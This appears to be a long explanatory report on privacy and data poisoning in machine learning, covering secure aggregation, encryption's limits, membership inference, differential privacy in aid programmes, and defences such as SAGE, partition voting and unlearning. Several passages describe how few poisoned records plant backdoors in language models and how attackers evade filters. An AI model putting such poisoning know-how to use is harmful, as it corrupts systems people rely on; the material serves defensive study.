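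Now suppose site B is dishonest and uses 900 instead of 7. It sends 118, and the server's total becomes 913. If the sites' numbers are normally below 10, the server can tell that something is wrong, but it cannot tell from the figures it received (861, 118 and 934) which site is responsible. The largest came from C, which was honest. The figures don't identify the site because any three numbers that add up to 913 could have produced them with some set of masks.

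Secure aggregation therefore makes poisoning harder to trace. Many robust ways of combining updates depend on finding sites that differ from the rest, which the server cannot do if it sees only the total. Sites can prove cryptographically that their numbers are within an agreed range without revealing the numbers. This check would block the 900, but it would not catch a false 9 because that value is within the range.

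The masks also fail if enough sites work together. If B and C share their numbers, they can subtract 7 and 9 from the total and learn that A holds 4.

### What the key cannot prevent

Encryption keeps data from people who do not have the key, but a system has to decrypt its answers for authorised users. A model gives the same answers whether a hospital trained it on an ordinary server, in protected hardware or across several sites with secure aggregation, provided the calculations were the same. If the model memorised a patient's notes, anyone with an account can try to extract them. Homomorphic encryption can help such an attacker, because the company that runs the model cannot read users' questions to spot suspicious ones.

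Encryption also does not protect a model from false records in its training data. The 20 invented households in the earlier example would move the cut-off just as far if the agency trained entirely on encrypted data. Staff would be less likely to notice the invented households because they could not look through the records.

Some kinds of encryption reveal tampering, so the system refuses to open a stored file if an attacker has changed it without the key. This protects a record after an interviewer saves it, but doesn't detect a lie the interviewer typed in. Homomorphic encryption lacks this protection because it has to let other people change encrypted numbers. In the example with the key 997, a dishonest cloud company could add 5 to 51,848, and the hospital's 4 would become a 9.

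### Records that outlast their encryption

Encryption also depends on certain mathematical problems remaining too hard to solve. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027.

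On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate result, a quantum attack on some problems involving lattices, the mathematical structures behind those newer standards. The attack has no practical use at present, because it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). But the homomorphic encryption that Yu and colleagues and You and colleagues used also relies on lattices with extra algebraic structure, and The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the result lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in such lattices. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called for alternative mathematics for computing on encrypted data, at least as a backup.

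These findings are not a reason to stop using encryption, and stolen credentials like those in the Beacon breach are a more pressing danger for most charities. The findings matter more for data that must stay secret for decades, because attackers can copy encrypted data today and keep it until they can decrypt it. The US National Security Agency says adversaries are already doing this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

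Recorded internet traffic is especially vulnerable to quantum computers. Many connections still agree on their temporary key using older methods that a large enough quantum computer could break. Someone who had recorded the whole exchange could then recover the key and read everything that followed. Stored files are usually safer because the ciphers that protect them do not depend on the same mathematics.

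A password in the data will probably be out of date by the time an attacker can read it, but a fingerprint won't be. If an agency registers a five-year-old refugee's fingerprints in 2026, they will still identify her in 2050, when she is 29. Her family ties and the reason her parents fled could also still put her in danger. Better encryption in 2030 would protect the agency's own copy and anything it sends after that, but not copies already made.

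The US government has told its agencies to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys in their most important systems by the end of 2030, and to move the remaining systems by 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. An aid agency that cannot upgrade everything at once should start with the connections that carry biometrics.

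## Can poisoned data be detected or made harmless?

Encryption does not stop someone with permission to enter data from adding a false record. An organisation can try to keep such records out by other means, find them before training, limit their effect on the model, or repair the model afterwards. Each approach stops some attacks and misses others, and researchers have tested most of these approaches on images, not on registries or case files.

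### Tracing each record to its source

The main official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends a provenance record, a log of where each piece of data came from and who changed it. Staff can add corrections to the log but cannot erase earlier entries, and each person signs their changes with a cryptographic key. If the log fails its check before a training run, the organisation should stop and look for what changed.

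The agencies recommend using hashes to check data from outside. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. Someone who publishes a list of web images can include each image's hash, and users can discard any download that does not match. This would defeat an attacker who buys an expired web address and replaces the image there. Hashes do not help with pages that change legitimately, such as Wikipedia's, where an attacker can make an edit just before a scheduled copy is made.

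A signature shows who entered a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. A bribed interviewer in Lebanon could have signed false answers. Still, once the agency had caught one false interview, it could have used the signatures to find every other interview by the same person.

Limiting how much data each person can contribute also helps. If 50 interviewers had shared the 4,364 Lebanese surveys equally, each would have done about 87, and an attacker who wanted 250 false ones would have had to recruit three interviewers.

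The agency could also send a second team to a random sample of households. If 250 of the 4,364 interviews were false, the chance that 50 visits would include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 250/4,364)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

With only 20 false interviews, the chance would be about 20%. An honest family's spending may change between visits, so the team should first check facts that change slowly, such as whether the family exists and how many members it has.

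An organisation that downloads a base model cannot make these checks on the original training data. The agencies advise it to ask the supplier to certify that the data contained no known compromised material, but the certification cannot cover material the supplier does not know is compromised. The agencies call filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor".

### Records that look wrong

An outlier test flags records that differ greatly from others with the same label. In the example with 200 households, the attacker added 20 records with a score of 100 and the label "ineligible", although genuine ineligible households averaged 40. A rule that removed every "ineligible" record with a score above 70 would catch all 20.

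An attacker who knew the rule would give the invented households a score of 70. The cut-off would then rise to 62.5 instead of 65, but the household at 62 would still lose its aid. Lowering the limit to 60 would protect that household, but it would also delete the record of any genuine household above 60 that the survey teams had found ineligible. The model needs those records to learn where its scores are misleading.

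Some poisoned data does not look unusual. In an attack called Beta Poisoning, the attacker blends genuine examples of one class and gives the blends the other class's label. The blends lie close together, near the middle of the first class. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) used this pattern to build two tests, one that checks for unusually close neighbours and one that measures distance from the class averages. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, both tests found every poisoned example without a false alarm. But both tests are tailored to this attack, so their perfect scores are weak evidence of how they would do against another. *Run-Off Election* (2023) describes a "cat and mouse" game in which stronger attacks quickly break defences that have no mathematical guarantee.

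Another kind of screening measures how a batch of records affects the model. The agency trains the model with and without the batch, then rejects the batch if it lowers accuracy on trusted records. If poisoned records move the cut-off from 60 to 65, the result changes only for households with scores in that range, so the trusted set must include enough of them. A backdoor would usually pass this test because it hardly affects accuracy on ordinary records.

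### Learning from two known poisons

Software can also compare new records with a trusted set, but many earlier methods need 100 to 10,000 examples that someone has verified as clean. Verifying them is difficult. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of images that an attacker had subtly altered without changing the labels. One detector performed worse than a random baseline when just one of its 100 supposedly clean images was poisoned.

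SAGE, the screening method that Han and colleagues developed, needs only 22 verified images from CIFAR-10. Twenty are clean, two from each class, and two are confirmed poisons. The software first learns from a separate collection, CIFAR-100, to give similar images similar features. It then calculates a score for every other training image:

score = (sum of e^(τs) over the 2 poisons) / (sum of e^(τs) over all 22 images)

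Here s is the similarity between two images, and a larger τ gives more weight to the closest matches. The software removes any image that scores 0.5 or more. For example, if τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisons and 0.5 to each clean image, its score is 0.67, so the software removes it.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 with 500 correctly labeled poisoned images among 50,000. The first three attacks in the table are meant to make the model misclassify one chosen image, and the other four plant backdoors. The ranges cover different strengths of attack.

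| Attack | Success, no defence | Success with SAGE | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 15–35% | 0% | 94.6% | 92.6–94.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 95–100% | 0% | 94.6% | 93.7–94.3% |
| Gradient Matching | 75–100% | 0–5% | 94.9% | 89.8–90.3% |
| Narcissus (backdoor) | 91.2% | 13.1% | 95.2% | 92.8% |
| Wicked-BadNets (backdoor) | 89.7% | 27.2% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
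| Wicked-SIG (backdoor) | 93.7% | 34.0% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Wicked-Blended (backdoor) | 93.8% | 46.2% | 94.7% | 94.7% |

Against the first three attacks, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, roughly a third to a half of which were harmless. Another method, EPIC, did equally well against one version of Gradient Matching but discarded about 20,000 images, compared with about 900 for SAGE. On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisons, but that was enough to cut one attack's success from 30% to 10%.

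The results against backdoors are much weaker. SAGE also needs two confirmed poisoned images, so it is useful only after an organisation has discovered an attack. An attacker who expected SAGE could make the poisoned images less alike, so that two known examples would be little help in finding the rest. This would probably make each image less effective, but Han and colleagues have not tested how well such an attack would work. They also caution that SAGE may do worse on medical images, and that other kinds of data would need separate tests.

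### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Some poison will get past any filter, so an organisation may also want to limit its effect during training. The NSA and its partners suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poison. This would work against the 20 invented households, but in later experiments Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data did little to stop a backdoor.

Voting offers a firmer guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method in which the agency divides its training records into groups, trains a separate model on each group, and accepts the answer that gets the most votes. A formula assigns each record to a group using only that record's contents, so adding a record cannot move any other record to a different group.

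Suppose there are 21 models, and 16 vote to give a family aid while 5 vote against. One added record enters one group and can change at most one vote. Five could reduce the result to 11 against 10, and the family would keep its aid. A sixth could reverse the decision. With no ties, the rule is

added records tolerated = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2, rounded down

The guarantee holds regardless of what the added records contain, even if the attacker knows the method. However, altering an existing record can affect two groups, because the altered version may belong in a different group. This family is therefore safe from at most two altered records. A family near the cut-off, with a vote of 11 to 10, has no guarantee against even one altered record.

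On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that the prediction would stay the same for at least half the test images against more than 500 added training images. On CIFAR-10, the figure was only nine. It rose to more than 300 changed labels when the attacker could change labels but not images, because every model could then learn from all the images while seeing only its own group's labels.

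According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each of the 21 models learns from about a twenty-first of the records.

### Medians, trimmed averages and noise

In federated learning, the server can replace the average of the sites' updates with a statistic less sensitive to extreme values. Suppose five hospitals send 4, 6, 7, 9 and 900 for one weight. The average is 185.2, but the median, or middle value, is 7. A trimmed average drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives about 7.3.

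A dishonest hospital can be less obvious by sending 9 instead of 900. Neither method then removes its influence completely, and the hospital can push the model in the same direction in every round. Abtahi and colleagues warn that attackers can calibrate their updates to stay within the normal range. These methods can also discard honest information, such as an unusual update from a hospital that treats most of the patients with a rare disease.

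Differentially private training also gives some protection, because it limits the influence of every record, including false ones. If δ is zero, adding k records can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). Suppose a family would lose its aid in 1% of training runs on clean data. At ε = 1, one false record could raise this to at most 2.7%, and three could raise it to at most 20%. For five, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the probability. The guarantee therefore limits the effect of a few false records but not of 250. Clipping and noise may still weaken a larger attack, though they also make the model less accurate.

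### Searching a finished model

An analyst can read the weights in a weighted sum like the Lebanese model. A large weight on a field that is "no" for nearly every household is suspicious. A neural network has too many weights to inspect this way, so defenders can instead run a trigger search, which looks for a small change that, when made to almost any input, causes the model to give the same answer. Han and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse, one defence of this type, assumes the defender has 1,000 verified clean examples.

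Searching for a trigger is much harder when it could be any phrase in a language model's input or a faint pattern across a whole image. The search also misses attacks that don't use a trigger, such as the one that moves the cut-off.

Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing the outputs of several independently built models. Some disagreement is normal, since even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. Their system would flag sudden increases in disagreement that affect one group of patients or one kind of decision, so that staff could investigate. They have not tested it and do not know how many false alarms it would raise. The models must also be trained on independent data. If an aid agency trained several models on the same falsified survey, they could all give the same wrong answer.

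### Does removing the records remove the poison?

Once an organisation has found poisoned records, it can delete them and retrain the model. In privacy cases, researchers judge other methods against this one. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that it can fail after poisoning, because the retrained model will learn the trigger again from any poisoned records that were not found.

Attacks differ in how many poisoned examples must remain after filtering for them to work. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor during pretraining but 100 did not, so removing most of the 250 might have prevented it. Fine-tuning needed only about 30 poisoned examples, so missing a few dozen could leave the backdoor in place.

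Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen records by adjusting the finished model instead of retraining it, which is expensive for a large model. One method changes the weights to increase the model's error on those records, the reverse of ordinary training. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies this method to models that summarise text. With about 1,000 detected poisoned records, the process took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor, and a standard measure of summary quality fell by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

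In 2025, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several unlearning methods using a list of every poisoned example, which a real defender would rarely have. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) reports that the methods still often failed to remove the planted behaviour across several kinds of attack and model. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) adds that the models retained patterns learned from the poison, such as a backdoor trigger.

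Existing unlearning methods quickly become less effective when the defender has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data, according to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026). Schoepf and Foster's method, designed for this situation, removed poison more effectively than the method it was based on and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes how attackers can also use poisoned records to make some kinds of unlearning much slower.

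Unlearning is therefore a poor substitute for retraining on data the organisation has checked. If the organisation has to use unlearning, it should test the repaired model on inputs that contain the trigger as well as on ordinary records.

### When privacy hides the attacker

Abtahi and colleagues argue that health privacy law can help an attacker avoid detection. In their hypothetical attack on medical transcription, each fake patient's visit looks normal, and only a comparison across patients would reveal that the visits follow the same script. They say that most hospitals avoid such large-scale checks on identifiable records because they fear breaking US health privacy law, and that the GDPR creates similar difficulties.

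Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge, however, that both legal systems allow some processing for health-care operations or security, and they describe the difficulties as "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". A hospital would have to document why it needs the check and decide who may see the results.

Secure aggregation creates a more direct conflict, because it rules out taking a median or trimmed average of the sites' updates. One compromise is to add up the updates in small groups. For example, 30 hospitals could form ten groups of three, and the server could take the median of the ten totals. A dishonest hospital would then distort only one total, and an investigator would have three suspects instead of 30. But each hospital's update would be hidden among only three, and any two hospitals in a group could together work out the third's update.

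An organization can also limit what an auditor of its records sees. At an aid agency, the auditor might receive codes for households and interviewers, the time of each entry, and a count of identical answers, but no names or medical conditions. If one interviewer had entered 40 nearly identical households in an afternoon, a colleague with the list matching codes to households could arrange visits to them, but only while the agency kept that list.

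These designs counter the claim that privacy and detection are incompatible, but there is little evidence of how well they work in practice. Abtahi and colleagues call for privacy-preserving auditing but report no test of it. Nobody appears to have published a trial on live patient or aid records, so it is unknown what share of poisoned data such an audit would catch.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires protection against data poisoning in systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data and pretrained components. The article does not specify how much poisoning a system must withstand or which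 defence it must use. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also fits an outside hacker better than an interviewer whose job is to enter records, although the sentence on data poisoning does not repeat it.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a few days earlier postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that control access to essential public services, now have until 2 December 2027, and that systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The Commission can also limit the Act's application where the rules for those products already contain equivalent requirements.

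Many of the technical standards that will explain how to comply with the EU AI Act are unfinished. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues found shortcomings in Article 15 and called for closer links between its legal terms and machine-learning research. Until the standards are finished, a hospital that buys a high-risk system will have to ask the supplier which attacks it tested, how many poisoned records it used, and whether it assumed the attacker knew the defence.

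## Why does having little data make these problems worse?

Data can be scarce in three ways. A small clinic may have few records. An agency with many records may have few verified labels, because each label requires a survey. The Lebanese registry covered nearly a million people, but its model was trained on only 4,364 labelled households. A dataset with many records and labels may still include few people from one district or minority. A group that made up 1% of the Lebanese survey would have had about 44 labelled households.

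### Twenty false records in datasets of different sizes

In the midpoint example, 20 invented households moved the cut-off from 60 to 65 when each class had 100 genuine households. With n genuine households in each class and k invented ones, the cut-off rises by

30k / (n + k)

| Genuine households in each class | Cut-off after 20 false records | False records needed to exclude the household at 62 |
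|---|---|---|
| 25 | 73.3 | 2 |
| 100 | 65 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 60.06 | 715 |

A large dataset does not protect a small group if the model has a separate weight for that group. Suppose a model like Lebanon's had a yes/no field for a district with 44 surveyed households. Every other household has a 0 in that field, so training sets the field's weight mainly from those 44. Because the model works with the logarithm of spending, if 20 of them reported twice their real spending, predicted spending across the district could rise by a factor of about 2^(20/44), or 1.37. A family's predicted spending of $70 a month would rise to $96, above the $87 line for severe vulnerability. The cap on the weights would reduce this effect somewhat. If the same 20 false answers were spread evenly over the whole survey, they would raise predictions by only about 0.3%.

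A large training set gives much less protection against backdoors, because clean records rarely contain the backdoor's trigger. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs stays nearly constant as the training set grows.

Poisoned records are easier to find in a small dataset. If 250 of 2,000 records are false, a team that checks 50 at random will almost certainly find at least one. If 250 of a million are false, the same check has about a 1.2% chance of finding one, and the team would have to check about 12,000 records to raise that to 95%. But some backdoors need far fewer false records. Nassiri and colleagues planted one in a 2,000-row table by poisoning ten rows, and checking 50 rows at random would find at least one of those ten only 22% of the time.

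### Coincidences that identify training records

A small dataset also makes membership inference easier, because coincidences in it can look like patterns. Suppose a clinic records 100 yes/no facts that have nothing to do with HIV, each true of half of all patients. If the training data include six patients with HIV, each fact has a 1 in 64 chance of being true of all six, so one or two probably will be. A model may then treat those facts as signs of HIV. With 60 such patients, this would almost never happen. *Stolen Memories* gives the example of a face-recognition model that identified Tony Blair in one training photograph by its pink background.

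These coincidences make a model more accurate on its training records than on new ones. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*, show that even a very simple attack can exploit the difference. The attacker guesses "member" whenever the model's answer is correct. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the share of correct guesses is

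(1 + g) / 2

where g is the model's accuracy on training records minus its accuracy on new ones. For the Texas hospital model that Shokri and colleagues attacked, g was 15 percentage points, so this attack would be 57.5% accurate without any shadow models. A small gap does not prove that a model is safe, because an attacker who holds the weights can sometimes detect coincidental patterns that barely affect its accuracy.

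### Four times the data, half the advantage

Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, measured how quickly this exposure falls as a dataset grows. They started with image models pretrained on a large general collection and trained a new last layer on each of six smaller datasets. They then ran the likelihood-ratio attack and a related one, RMIA, which is designed to work with fewer shadow models. The results of both followed a power law, although RMIA's were less stable:

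log(TPR − FPR) = −β log S − β₀

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, S is the number of training examples per class, and β and β₀ are constants. Random guessing would flag members and non-members at the same rate, so TPR − FPR is the attacker's advantage over guessing.

Tobaben and colleagues also derived the law from a simplified model that stores only the average of each class, much like the midpoint rule. One person's record moves that average by an amount proportional to 1/S. Random variation in the other records, which the attacker does not know, moves it by an amount proportional to 1/√S. The attacker has to detect the person's effect against this variation, and the ratio of the two is proportional to 1/√S. So β is 1/2, and four times as much data halves the attacker's advantage.

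The table gives the results of the likelihood-ratio attack on a model that sorted microscope images of tissue into two classes. The amount of data quadruples from one row to the next.

| Examples per class | Members found at a 10% false positive rate | Advantage, in percentage points | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 26.6% | 16.6 | 3.2% |
| 1,024 | 19.1% | 9.1 | 1.5% |
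| 4,096 | 14.4% | 4.4 | 0.7% |
| 16,384 | 11.8% | 1.8 | 0.3% |
| 65,536 | 10.5% | 0.5 | 0.2% |

Across the six datasets, the fitted β was 0.51 at a 10% false positive rate and 0.63 at 0.1%. Very small datasets were much more exposed. With only eight CIFAR-10 photographs per class, the attack found 46% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

These figures are averages, and extra data protected the most exposed record much less. For that record in the tissue images, β was about 0.27, so halving the attacker's advantage would take about 13 times as much data. Tobaben and colleagues used the fitted law to estimate how much data would match the limit that differential privacy sets at ε = 1, where an attack can find at most about 27% of members at a 10% false positive rate. The average record would need 160 examples per class, but the most exposed one would need 7 million. At ε = 0.25, the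 figures are 5,400 and 5.5 billion. The largest estimates extend far beyond the tested data and are not guarantees, but even 7 million examples per class is about 30 times the number of households in the Lebanese registry.

### From tissue images to registries

The reasoning about averages does not depend on images, so exposure should also fall as a registry grows, though the exact numbers may differ. Models trained from scratch were more exposed than the law predicted. An attacker who already knows many of the other records, as an interviewer might, also faces less of the random variation that hides each person.

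But the measured values are probably too high. Researchers usually train their test models on random halves of one fixed pool, so the models share many records and differ less than models trained on fresh data would. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that this makes attacks look stronger than they are, both on the same collection of tissue images and on a census table. In the HIV clinic example, the two bell curves give a true AUC of 0.92, but this kind of test could report 0.98. Tobaben and colleagues used random halves at every size, so the error should affect β less than the individual values.

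*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers exaggerate the danger by training models on small subsets of the available data, whereas important real systems typically use large and diverse datasets. This is a fair criticism of claims about a national hospital network, but an agency with a few hundred labels does have a small dataset.

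Direct tests on small tables have found substantial leaks. In *TabPATE*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) attacked a pretrained tabular model, which reads a set of labelled rows each time it makes a prediction. They used five tables with 748 to 5,404 rows.

| What the attacker can do | Members found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| See only the model's decisions | 1.4% |
| See its probabilities | 9.9% |
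| See only its decisions, and add rows | 29.7% |
| See its probabilities, and add rows | 75.4% |

Hiding the probabilities therefore helps a lot, but much less if the attacker can also add records. As with images, some people are much more exposed than the average. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a table of maternal health records, attacks on the most exposed record were nearly 100% accurate with two such models.

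Some of the most exposed people belong to groups with few records. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) calculated the attack's AUC for each patient in seven clinical datasets. Overall, the attack did little better than guessing, but every dataset contained some highly exposed patients. In emergency-department records, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. Some patients remained exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as their age, sex, symptoms and vital signs.

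### Protection costs more when numbers are small

Differential privacy at ε = 0.5 adds noise that averages two households whatever the count, which is an error of 17% for a count of 12 but only 0.17% for a count of 1,200. About one time in seven, the error would be four or more households, so a count of 12 could appear as 8 or 16. Reducing the average error for a count of 12 to 0.17% would require an ε of 50, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. The agency could instead combine ten districts of 12 households and add noise once to the total of 120. The average error would fall to 1.7%, but planners would no longer know how many of those households were in each district.

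k-anonymity has a similar cost. Suppose the 12 households live in three villages, with seven in one, three in another and two in the last, and the agency requires each village group to have at least five. The seven can keep their village's name, but the agency has to merge the other five households into one group or delete them. Deleting them would remove 42% of the records. With ten times as many households in each village, the agency could leave all three names unchanged.

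Private training also works less well with little data. On the five small tables, Wahdany and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each class, where guessing scores 50%. It was 76.7% without privacy protection, but fell to 71.2% at ε = 10 and 55.6% at ε = 1 with a private method designed for tables like these. A neural network trained with clipped gradients and noise scored about 52% at both settings, so it had learned almost nothing.

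Screening for poisoned data is weaker when an agency has few verified records. If 5% of households have scores between the old and new cut-offs, a trusted set of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them, and a before-and-after test would then show no change. With 200 trusted households, the chance is almost zero. Voting is also harder, because splitting 200 records among 21 models leaves each with only nine or ten to train on.

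### Remedies and the new exposure each brings

A pretrained model needs fewer local examples because it has already learned general patterns elsewhere, but it also brings risks. It may contain a backdoor from the supplier, and if the agency trains only the last layer, it may be vulnerable to the clean-label attack of Shafahi and colleagues. Larger models can also expose more people. In a test on skin images, Knolle and colleagues found that no patients had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest network, but about one in ten did with a much larger pretrained one. The networks also differed in size and design, so the test does not show how much of the increase came from pretraining.

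Pretrained tabular models usually need the agency's labelled rows, or unprotected summaries of them, for every prediction. Alrawajfeh and colleagues built PrivTab, which reads the rows once, produces a summary with differential privacy, and makes all its predictions from that summary. They pretrained it on simulated tables, so its pretraining exposes nobody's records. On 33 datasets it outperformed two standard private models when the privacy settings were moderate or strong, and its lead over a private neural network was largest on small datasets. PrivTab is therefore promising for small agencies, although they still have to scale their columns without revealing exact values.

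If four agencies of equal size pooled their records, the power law suggests that the attacker's average advantage would halve. In the midpoint example, four agencies with 25 households per class each would have 100 per class between them, so 20 false records would move the cut-off to 65 instead of 73.3. But the false records would affect families at all four agencies, even if the attacker had access to only one. Federated learning would avoid copying everyone's records to one place, but it would not stop membership attacks on the finished model.

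Synthetic records can make a dataset look larger without adding information about real people. If 20 of a class's 45 records are false, a generator that copies the pattern faithfully could produce 10,000 records, about 4,400 of which reflect the false ones. The cut-off would stay near 73.3 but might seem reliable because the dataset is so large. Synthetic data can also weaken privacy. *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) reports that a generator reveals more about its training records when it has fewer of them. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that models trained on synthetic tables still carried a detectable signal of the real datasets behind them. Part of that signal can come from overall statistics, so it does not necessarily identify a person.

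A simpler model has less capacity to memorise individuals. In *Tab-MIA* (2025), larger language models fine-tuned on tables were more exposed to privacy attacks than smaller ones, and each extra pass through the data increased the risk. An agency with few records should therefore avoid compensating by training on them repeatedly.

The type of model also matters. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, trained 200 models of each type on random halves of a set of emergency-department patients. They tested whether including a patient in the training data changed the predictions for that patient's records. They detected a change for 93.5% of training records with a random forest, 3.6% with a neural network and 0.8% with logistic regression. Detecting a change across 200 models does not mean an attacker could identify the patient from a single model.

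Logistic regression is therefore a sensible choice for a small sensitive dataset, but it has weaknesses. Khan and Abusaqer found that random false labels hurt it more than they hurt a random forest. Its short list of weights is also easy to copy and use for model inversion.

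## How much does privacy protection cost when aid depends on the data?

The errors that privacy protection adds to an aid programme can leave a poor family without help. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have estimated this effect for programmes that use mobile phone records, first for decisions about places and then for decisions about people.

### Counting journeys during an epidemic

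Phone companies record which antenna handles each call or text. If a subscriber uses a phone in one district and then in another, the company can count a trip. Health officials can use these counts to predict where a disease will spread, and aid agencies can use them to see where people have fled.

Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock (2024), in *Privacy guarantees for personal mobility data in humanitarian response*, tested a way to release daily counts of trips between every pair of areas with differential privacy. Software adds Laplace noise to each count, rounds the result and replaces anything below 15 with zero.

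The epidemic simulations used 305 days of records from 7.12 million Afghan subscribers. Each simulation began with 1% of people in one area infected, and officials imposed restrictions wherever the estimated infection rate passed 20%. The table compares decisions based on the protected counts (ε = 0.5) with those based on the raw counts.

| Where the epidemic began | Areas used | Decisions that matched | Restrictions imposed that the raw data supported | Restrictions the raw data called for that officials imposed |
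|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul | Provinces | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Kabul | Districts | 91% | 79% | 80% |
| Hirat | Provinces | 96% | 85% | 85% |
| Hirat | Districts | 72% | 33% | 35% |
| Random area | Provinces | 97% | 89% | 89% |
| Random area | Districts | 79% | 52% | 53% |

The matching rate makes the results look better than they are, because it includes every day on which neither version of the data would have led to action. When the epidemic began in Hirat and officials worked by district, they missed about two-thirds of the restrictions they would have imposed using the raw data. About two-thirds of those they did impose were in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Weaker protection helped only a little, with 77% of decisions in this case matching at ε = 1.

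Hirat did worse than Kabul because fewer people travel from it. On an average day, there were 3,733 trips out of Hirat and 18,602 out of Kabul. If these trips were spread evenly over the 33 other provinces, Hirat would average 113 per route and Kabul 564. The noise therefore distorts Hirat's counts more, and more of its routes probably fall below 15 and disappear. Dividing the country into 421 districts instead of 34 provinces makes the counts even smaller.

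### Finding people who have fled

Kohli and colleagues also tested whether protected counts could direct aid after an emergency. They used one week of records from the 2015 battle of Kunduz in Afghanistan, which displaced more than 100,000 people, and one week from the 2008 Lake Kivu earthquake in Rwanda. The last column shows how often the protected and raw data gave the same top three destinations.

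| Emergency and areas used | Trips out, raw data | Trips out, ε = 0.5 | Error | Top three destinations correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, provinces | 49,994 | 48,725 | 2.54% | 90.5% |
| Kunduz, districts | 87,007 | 82,671 | 4.98% | 90.5% |
| Lake Kivu, districts | 32,627 | 29,930 | 8.27% | 95.2% |
| Lake Kivu, sectors (smaller areas) | 51,102 | 47,331 | 7.38% | 100% |

Every total is too low because the software deletes small counts. An agency could allow for this when it orders supplies, but some places are undercounted more than others. A village that receives 12 people from each of several places may seem to have received nobody, because each group's count is small enough to be deleted.

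Because the software deletes small counts, stronger privacy can also make totals more accurate, even though it makes individual counts less accurate. For Kunduz by province, the error was 1.98% at ε = 0.1 (stronger privacy) and 2.61% at ε = 1. A true count of 10 has a 32% chance of reaching 15 after noise at ε = 0.1, but only a 0.6% chance at ε = 1. The extra noise therefore inflates some small counts enough to keep them from being deleted, which partly offsets the loss of the others.

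### Protecting a trip or a person

The privacy guarantee in these results covers single trips, so frequent travelers get weaker protection, as would patients who visit a clinic many times if each visit were protected separately. Over the 305 days, the average subscriber made 14 trips between provinces, for a total ε of 7, and 52 between districts, for a total ε of 26. Kohli and colleagues describe an ε of 7 as at most a sevenfold gain for an attacker, but the definition of differential privacy allows a probability to change by a factor of about 1,100 at that value.

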